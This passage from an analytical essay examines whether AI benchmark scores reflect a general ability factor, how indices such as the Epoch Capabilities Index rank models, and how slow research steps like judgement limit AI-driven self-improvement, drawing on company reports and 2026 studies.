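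Kearns's other evidence against a dominant factor is weaker than it looks, because the factor disappeared when he changed the scale of the scores, whether or not he accounted for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. A model that included size gave factors of 41%, 36% and 14%, and he concluded that the dominant factor had been illusory. But that model also put the scores on a different scale, to allow for guessing and for the limit at 100%. When he changed the scale without including size, the factors were 41%, 37% and 14%.

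Even if Kearns is right about size, the general factor would still be meaningful, because size would be a common cause of many abilities. Spearman was looking for such a cause in people, and engineers can increase size.

The samples also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the public leaderboard that Kearns used, and notes that many are modified or merged versions of a few original models. If 4,000 models belonged to 40 families of 100, and scores within a family correlated at 0.8, the average score could be estimated only about as precisely as from 50 unrelated models. The paper adopted a factor model with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, so part of what a test measures is specific to that test.

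Krakauer adds that all these models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. The text they share can't explain why some models do better than others. But companies differ in how much text they collect and how well they select it, and a better collection is likely to improve many skills at once.

A company with enough money can also prepare its models for all the popular benchmarks, which would make the scores rise together even if the models improved at little else. Some models have seen the test questions during training. Kearns cites studies in which trivial changes, such as different names in an arithmetic problem, altered scores considerably. People who take IQ tests are less likely to have seen the questions, because publishers try to keep them secret.

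### Two systems that change places

AI systems can have uneven abilities even when those abilities are strongly correlated. These are the reported scores of two leading models of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like puzzles by trial and error.

| | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
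| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% | 30.16% |

Which model is better overall depends on how much each test counts. If ARC-AGI-3 has weight w and the exam has the rest, Astra's lead is

32.54w − 6.4(1 − w)

Astra has the higher weighted score when w is more than 6.4/38.94, or about 16.4%. If the tests count equally, Astra leads by about 60 to 47. When w is 10%, Opus leads by about 60 to 58.

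People who build an index may determine which model ranks first without discussing weights. Suppose they take a simple average of one puzzle test and several exams on which the two models score as they do on this one. With five exams, the puzzle test has a sixth of the weight and Astra is narrowly ahead. If they add a sixth exam, Opus takes the lead.

The comparison also depends on how the tests were run. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, treats 62.7% as the fair score for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because Astra was tested with the foundation's standard software. Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own method of managing the information given to the model. Using that score would lower the threshold from 16.4% to 8.4%. On the exam, "with tools" can cover different tools and amounts of computing, and a gap of 6.4 points is small enough for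 such differences to matter. Astra's lead on the puzzles is therefore much more secure than Opus's lead on the exam. Both companies release new models every few months, so the comparison applies to these two models, not to the companies' current positions.

A reversal like this is weak evidence against a general factor. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.73, as in Ilić and Gignac's data, the tests will rank about 24% of all pairs of models in opposite orders. Reversals should be even more common among the leading models, which are close together in general ability. Comparing Astra with Opus is therefore weak evidence about how abilities correlate across all models, just as comparing two eminent scientists with different strengths would be weak evidence about how abilities correlate across people.

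The contrast between AI systems and people is sharper. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models puzzles based on Raven's matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning in which people complete a grid of patterns. The puzzles used either pictures or strings of characters. These are the results when the models chose from eight possible answers.

| | Puzzles in text | Puzzles in pictures |
|---|---|---|
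| People | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 28% |

Only nine people tried the text puzzles, and the figure for pictures comes from an earlier study. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so newer models may do better. But the difference is large, and no single ranking of GPT-5 and people fits both columns.

Across the ten models, scores on the picture puzzles barely correlated with average scores on the standard benchmarks (0.09). Among the six models that had both scores, picture puzzle results correlated strongly (0.87) with results on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Standard benchmarks may therefore not measure an ability that both kinds of puzzle require, though six models is a very small sample.

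The answer format can also change which model scores higher. When models chose from eight options on the text puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54%. When they had to write their own answers to the same puzzles, Claude fell to 38.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the researchers had switched off Claude's step-by-step reasoning for these puzzles after it kept running out of space before answering.

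### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Zhu, the original study put 179 models on a single scale using 38 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover programming, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks that a system carries out on its own (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

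The index uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard the tests are and how able the test-takers are at the same time. In its simplest form, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system whose ability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%. It scores about 73% if its ability is one unit higher and about 27% if it is one unit lower. This lets researchers compare systems that have never taken the same test.

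1. R takes both tests, and scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The second test is therefore one unit harder.
2. P takes only the first test and scores 73%, so its ability is one unit above that test's difficulty.
3. Q takes only the second test and also scores 73%, so its ability is two units above the first test's difficulty.
4. Q is therefore one unit more able than P, although they have the same percentage.

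This helps because old benchmarks become too easy and few systems are tested on all the new ones. The resulting order also doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. *Messier* (2026) describes a separate collection of tasks that ranked 74 models in much the same order as the index, with a rank correlation of 0.84. If abilities follow a bell curve, the two rankings would still order roughly one pair of models in six differently.

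The index does not show where a system is strong or weak. Under the formula above, the more able system should do better on every test, so no choice of abilities and difficulties can reproduce the scores of Astra and Opus. The method must treat one of the two results as an error. It would do the same with a model that was excellent at programming and very bad at everything else, the kind of model that matters most in the dispute over self-improvement.

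The index's scale is also arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* reports that Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as the Celsius scale was set using the freezing and boiling points of water. GPT-5's score is 15% higher, but that doesn't make it 15% more capable, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. The index can combine many more benchmarks, but it is harder to interpret.

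Ratios of scores on the index aren't meaningful, so it can't show whether each generation brings the proportionate gain that Chalmers's argument requires. It is better suited to METR's claim that progress sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate. That claim compares two gains in points, so it doesn't depend on where the scale starts or how large a point is. But the comparison is valid only if a point represents the same amount of progress throughout the scale.

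### A profile as a definition

According to Krakauer, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2025 that uses the ability profile itself. To count as AGI, a system must be at least as versatile and as skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence.

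If a system must reach the adult level in every ability on the list, nobody has to decide how many points of mathematics make up for a point of memory. GPT-5's results on the text puzzles would not make up for its results on the picture puzzles. Such a profile also shows engineers which abilities are missing, which a single index can't do.

Ilić and Gignac argue that "general intelligence" in AI, as in psychology, should refer to positive correlations between test scores, not to a level of skill. They point out that psychologists find a general factor at every level of human ability. By their standard, a group of very weak systems could show general intelligence if the stronger ones were stronger at everything. A single system could meet Hendrycks's standard even if no other systems existed.

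Hendrycks's definition still depends on a list of abilities that psychologists drew up by studying how people differ. The list may omit abilities that every healthy adult has, even ones that are difficult for a machine, because they hardly affect differences in people's test scores. It may also include abilities that a machine doesn't need to improve itself. For example, a system could understand speech less well than an adult and still be better than any person at designing its successor. The definition is therefore a reasonable test of whether a machine can do what people do, but a poor test of whether it can improve itself.

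### What follows when programming improves

Chalmers's argument requires the abilities we care about to rise along with the self-amplifying one, which he suggested could be programming. The benchmarks appear to support him strongly. In Haznitrama and colleagues' data, the two programming tests have the second and third highest loadings on the general factor. A model that is one standard deviation better than another on LiveCodeBench should be about 0.71 standard deviations better on Humanity's Last Exam, which is the product of the two tests' loadings (0.926 × 0.768). Krakauer found one exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU, but he had few models with both scores.

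These figures compare different models, so they can't be used to predict what happens when someone improves one model's programming ability. Schmiedek and colleagues similarly could learn little about changes within each person from correlations between people. The effect on other abilities probably depends on how the model is improved. If a self-improving system built a successor with a larger network and trained it on more text of every kind, the 0.71 would be a reasonable first guess for the gain on the exam, because current models differ in much the same ways. If it only gave its successor more practice at programming, the gain on the exam could be zero.

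Changes in a single model's scores on different benchmarks could even be negatively correlated. Hardy and colleagues report that the training developers do after the main phase can raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others, and that gains from scaling up on one benchmark can be accompanied by losses on another. A general factor can exist across thousands of models even if individual models show such losses.

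The correlation condition is therefore plausible for the academic skills that benchmarks measure, as long as improvements come from general methods. There is much less evidence about scientific judgement or the ability to make peace, because hardly any benchmarks test them. Researchers could run an experiment in which they train some copies of a model only on programming and others on an equal amount of unrelated material, then test all of them on everything else. If the copies trained on programming were also better at chemistry and at giving advice, that would be much stronger evidence for Chalmers's second premise than any correlation across existing models.

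## Bottlenecks: how weak abilities limit self-improvement

A system could become far better at programming, and at everything that improves with programming, without speeding up AI research much. Researchers also have to choose questions, design experiments, run them and judge the results. If one of these steps stays slow, it is a *bottleneck*, a step that limits the speed of the whole process. Bottlenecks are the main reason uneven abilities matter for self-improvement.

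### The arithmetic of slow steps

As a made-up example, suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and an AI system does some of the tasks 50 times faster.

| Task | Days without AI | Days if AI writes the code | Days if AI also designs and runs the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Designing experiments | 15 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Writing code | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
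| Running experiments | 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Judging results | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60.8 | 21.6 |

Speeding up the coding alone makes the project only 1.6 times as fast. Speeding up all three tasks, which used to take 80 of the 100 days, makes it 4.6 times as fast. In general, if a share f of the work goes s times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of the work gets faster. If a system does 80% of the work 50 times faster, the whole job gets about 4.6 times faster. If it does 95% of the work 50 times faster, the whole job gets about 14.5 times faster. Even an infinitely fast system could only raise these figures to 5 and 20, because the remaining work takes as long as before.

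In the last column, choosing questions and judging results take up 93% of the time. Doubling the coding speed again would save less than half a day, while choosing questions twice as fast would save five days. If a system kept improving only at its best tasks, each improvement would therefore speed up research less than the one before. Research would continue, but its speed would level off at about five times the human pace.

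In the formula, f is the share of total time that the work took before AI sped it up. Readers can easily confuse f with other shares, such as the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. If coding takes 40% of research time and Claude does 80% of the coding 50 times faster, f is only 0.32, and research goes less than 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic also says that human review of this code has become a new bottleneck.

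The formula assumes that people keep doing the slow tasks at their usual speed. Suppose instead that the system had to work alone, and took ten times as long as people to choose questions and judge results. The project would take about 202 days, twice as long as it took without AI, even though the same system could speed up research more than fourfold with people's help. If a second AI system chose questions and judged results ten times faster than people, the project would take 3.6 days, although neither system was good at everything.

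### When one ability can make up for another

The formula also assumes that the tasks can't replace one another, so fast coding can't make up for slow judgement. In real research, strength at one task can sometimes make up for weakness at another. Suppose an experienced researcher's ideas work one time in five, and an AI system's ideas work one time in fifty. The system has to test ten times as many ideas for each success, but if it can test each one 50 times faster, it finds successes five times as fast as the researcher.

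Trying many ideas only works if someone can tell which ones succeeded. Testing them also uses a lot of computing power, which fast thinking doesn't supply.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses several possible bottlenecks, including computing power, data and AI systems' "lack of taste" in research. Whether any of them holds up progress depends on how easily researchers can substitute something else for it. The paper describes one inconclusive attempt to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. Revenue from better AI systems may ease some of the shortages by letting companies buy more chips.

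### Armstrong's specialists

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes a model in which a specialist can beat a generalist despite the specialist's weaknesses. He imagines AI systems with social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and multiplies the three scores to get a system's power. A very low score greatly reduces that power, but a high enough score elsewhere can make up for it.

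He then supposes that the three designs below take equal effort to build. The last column, which is not part of his model, treats the scores as speeds at three equal tasks that a system has to do one after another.

| Scores | Power in Armstrong's model | Average speed on three equal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 | 7.3 |

The extreme specialist has the most power but is the slowest to finish all three tasks. Armstrong's result therefore depends on multiplying the scores, which he offers as a simple assumption, without measurements. Multiplying might suit a contest in which one great strength can overwhelm an opponent, but it suits a research project less well if every step has to be finished.

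The result also depends on specialists being easy to build. The specialist's scores add up to 110 and the generalist's to 30. If the same effort always produced 30 points in total, however designers divided them, a system with scores of 20, 5 and 5 would have a power of only 500, half the generalist's. Armstrong suggests that specialists might be easier to build because improving the spatial ability of a socially brilliant system might upset a delicate balance, or because recursive self-improvement might be easier in a narrow domain.

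He also assumes that specialists are hard to combine. In his example, merging (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) produces only (21, 21, 5), which has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone. A perfect combination would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

Readers challenged several of these assumptions in the comments:

- **Combining specialists.** One reader pointed out that a good method already exists for combining the predictions of different experts. The reply was that it works for experts on the same question. Someone planning a voyage like Columbus's has to divide her time between courting royal patrons, inspecting ships and testing the crew, and a specialist in one of these can't tell her how much time the others deserve.
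- **Evolution.** Another reader asked why, if specialists are so effective, evolution hadn't filled every niche with them before people came along and learned to do thousands of different jobs. Armstrong doubted that evolution was a good guide, and suggested that a little understanding and planning may go a long way.
- **Flexibility.** A narrow system may have only one plan, while a general one can search for an approach that works.
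- **Human partners.** A narrow system gains some of the general ability it lacks as soon as a person uses it.

AI companies already have skilled researchers to work alongside their systems, but a collection of specialist AI systems that had to work without people would face Tooby's coordination problem.

### Engineering is ahead of judgement

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems are much better at carrying out research than at directing it. Much of this evidence comes from the companies that build the systems.

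Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible. By the company's figures, its models averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the company's real training runs have not become 52 times faster. People also set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

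In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested systems on questions that had no such measure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an *agent* (a program that can carry out many steps on its own) running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

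The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Of the 11 of the researchers' collaborators who answered a question about how the agents would do, 9 had predicted that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those the original authors had first tried. Within ten hours, they had tested the most ambitious ones on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A reviewer called one agent's general conclusion from a few failed tests "a huge leap".

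Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, although they needed to rethink the research. This suggests that AI systems may be better at criticising research than at doing it, in which case companies could use their criticism to train them to do better research. But both papers were poor, so the reviewer's verdicts don't show whether it can tell good research from bad.

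Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

Some evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, was about to go off course, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the work, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model from April 2026.

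Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, Claude's suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, although Anthropic ran the test itself and used its own model as the judge.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes people supplying much of the direction. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by the company's research staff. Yet in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

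These figures come from OpenAI itself and are hard to interpret. A one-minute correction and an hour of fixing the agents' work both count as an intervention. Planning also takes far fewer words than code, so its small share of the agents' output may understate how much planning they do. Still, OpenAI says that people continue to set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

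### How much research depends on judgement

In response to worries about judgement, Anthropic argues that AI research needs less of it than people think. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. If this is right, AI can speed up a very large share of research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on the open-ended research they tested.

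Anthropic adds that progress would still compound if Claude never developed good research judgement, because people could spend most of their time on the few per cent of the work that sets its direction. This claim is too strong. If 5% of the original work stayed at human speed, research could go at most 20 times as fast, however much Claude's other abilities improved. It could accelerate beyond that only if something also sped up the last 5% or allowed researchers to manage with less of it.

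### How much faster research is going

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the company's index of research automation. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic produced these figures itself from internal messages and other documents.

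The overall gain in speed seems to be much smaller. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This too is the company's own assessment.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that the index measures shares of research time, and that the 26% Claude leads goes 50 times as fast. If the 64% that people and Claude share goes 1.5 times as fast and the last 10% doesn't change, research as a whole goes about 1.9 times as fast. Most of the remaining time is spent on the shared work.

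Employees' own estimates are higher. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its latest model as they would without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an outside review of an earlier company report, also warns that accurate answers are difficult to get from surveys like this. Even accurate answers could exceed the company's overall gain, because a researcher who produces more code may have to wait longer for reviews or chips.

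METR also criticised the company's earlier argument for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. The formula supports this criticism, since AI that made 80% of the work 50 times faster would more than quadruple the overall pace while still leaving essential tasks to people.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Faster research doesn't by itself mean that AI progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which companies stop adding staff and computing power. Progress would then keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to make the next one come even faster. They estimate how strong this feedback would have to be, measuring AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

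1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year. (Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to reach a given level of capability.) The calculation therefore assumes that tripling the effort eventually triples the efficiency.
2. Tripling the efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to triple research effort again. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

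They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% per point since companies launched coding agents. At that rate, seven points multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3. The next round multiplies it by about 1.5 and the one after by about 1.2, so the effect fades. They conclude that the loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet, but that it has been getting stronger.

This conclusion is very uncertain. The 9% comes from engineers' reported productivity gains, which may be too high and may not apply to the rest of research. The 15% threshold could also be wrong. The paper cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows as much as tenfold a year. If that figure were right and nothing else in the calculation changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough.

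The speed of AI progress alone doesn't show whether self-improvement has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow. This number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In this model, the loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification. The shift to self-amplification depends on how research is organised and need not happen at any particular level of AI capability.

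Uneven abilities could also produce a burst of progress that later fades. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times more efficient makes the whole less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt", and point out that some improvements also have a low limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, can at most become twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

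Cunningham and colleagues also allow that, as Chalmers suggested, the abilities needed for self-improvement could improve quickly while others lag. The others might lag, for example, because there is too little data for AI systems to learn them from.
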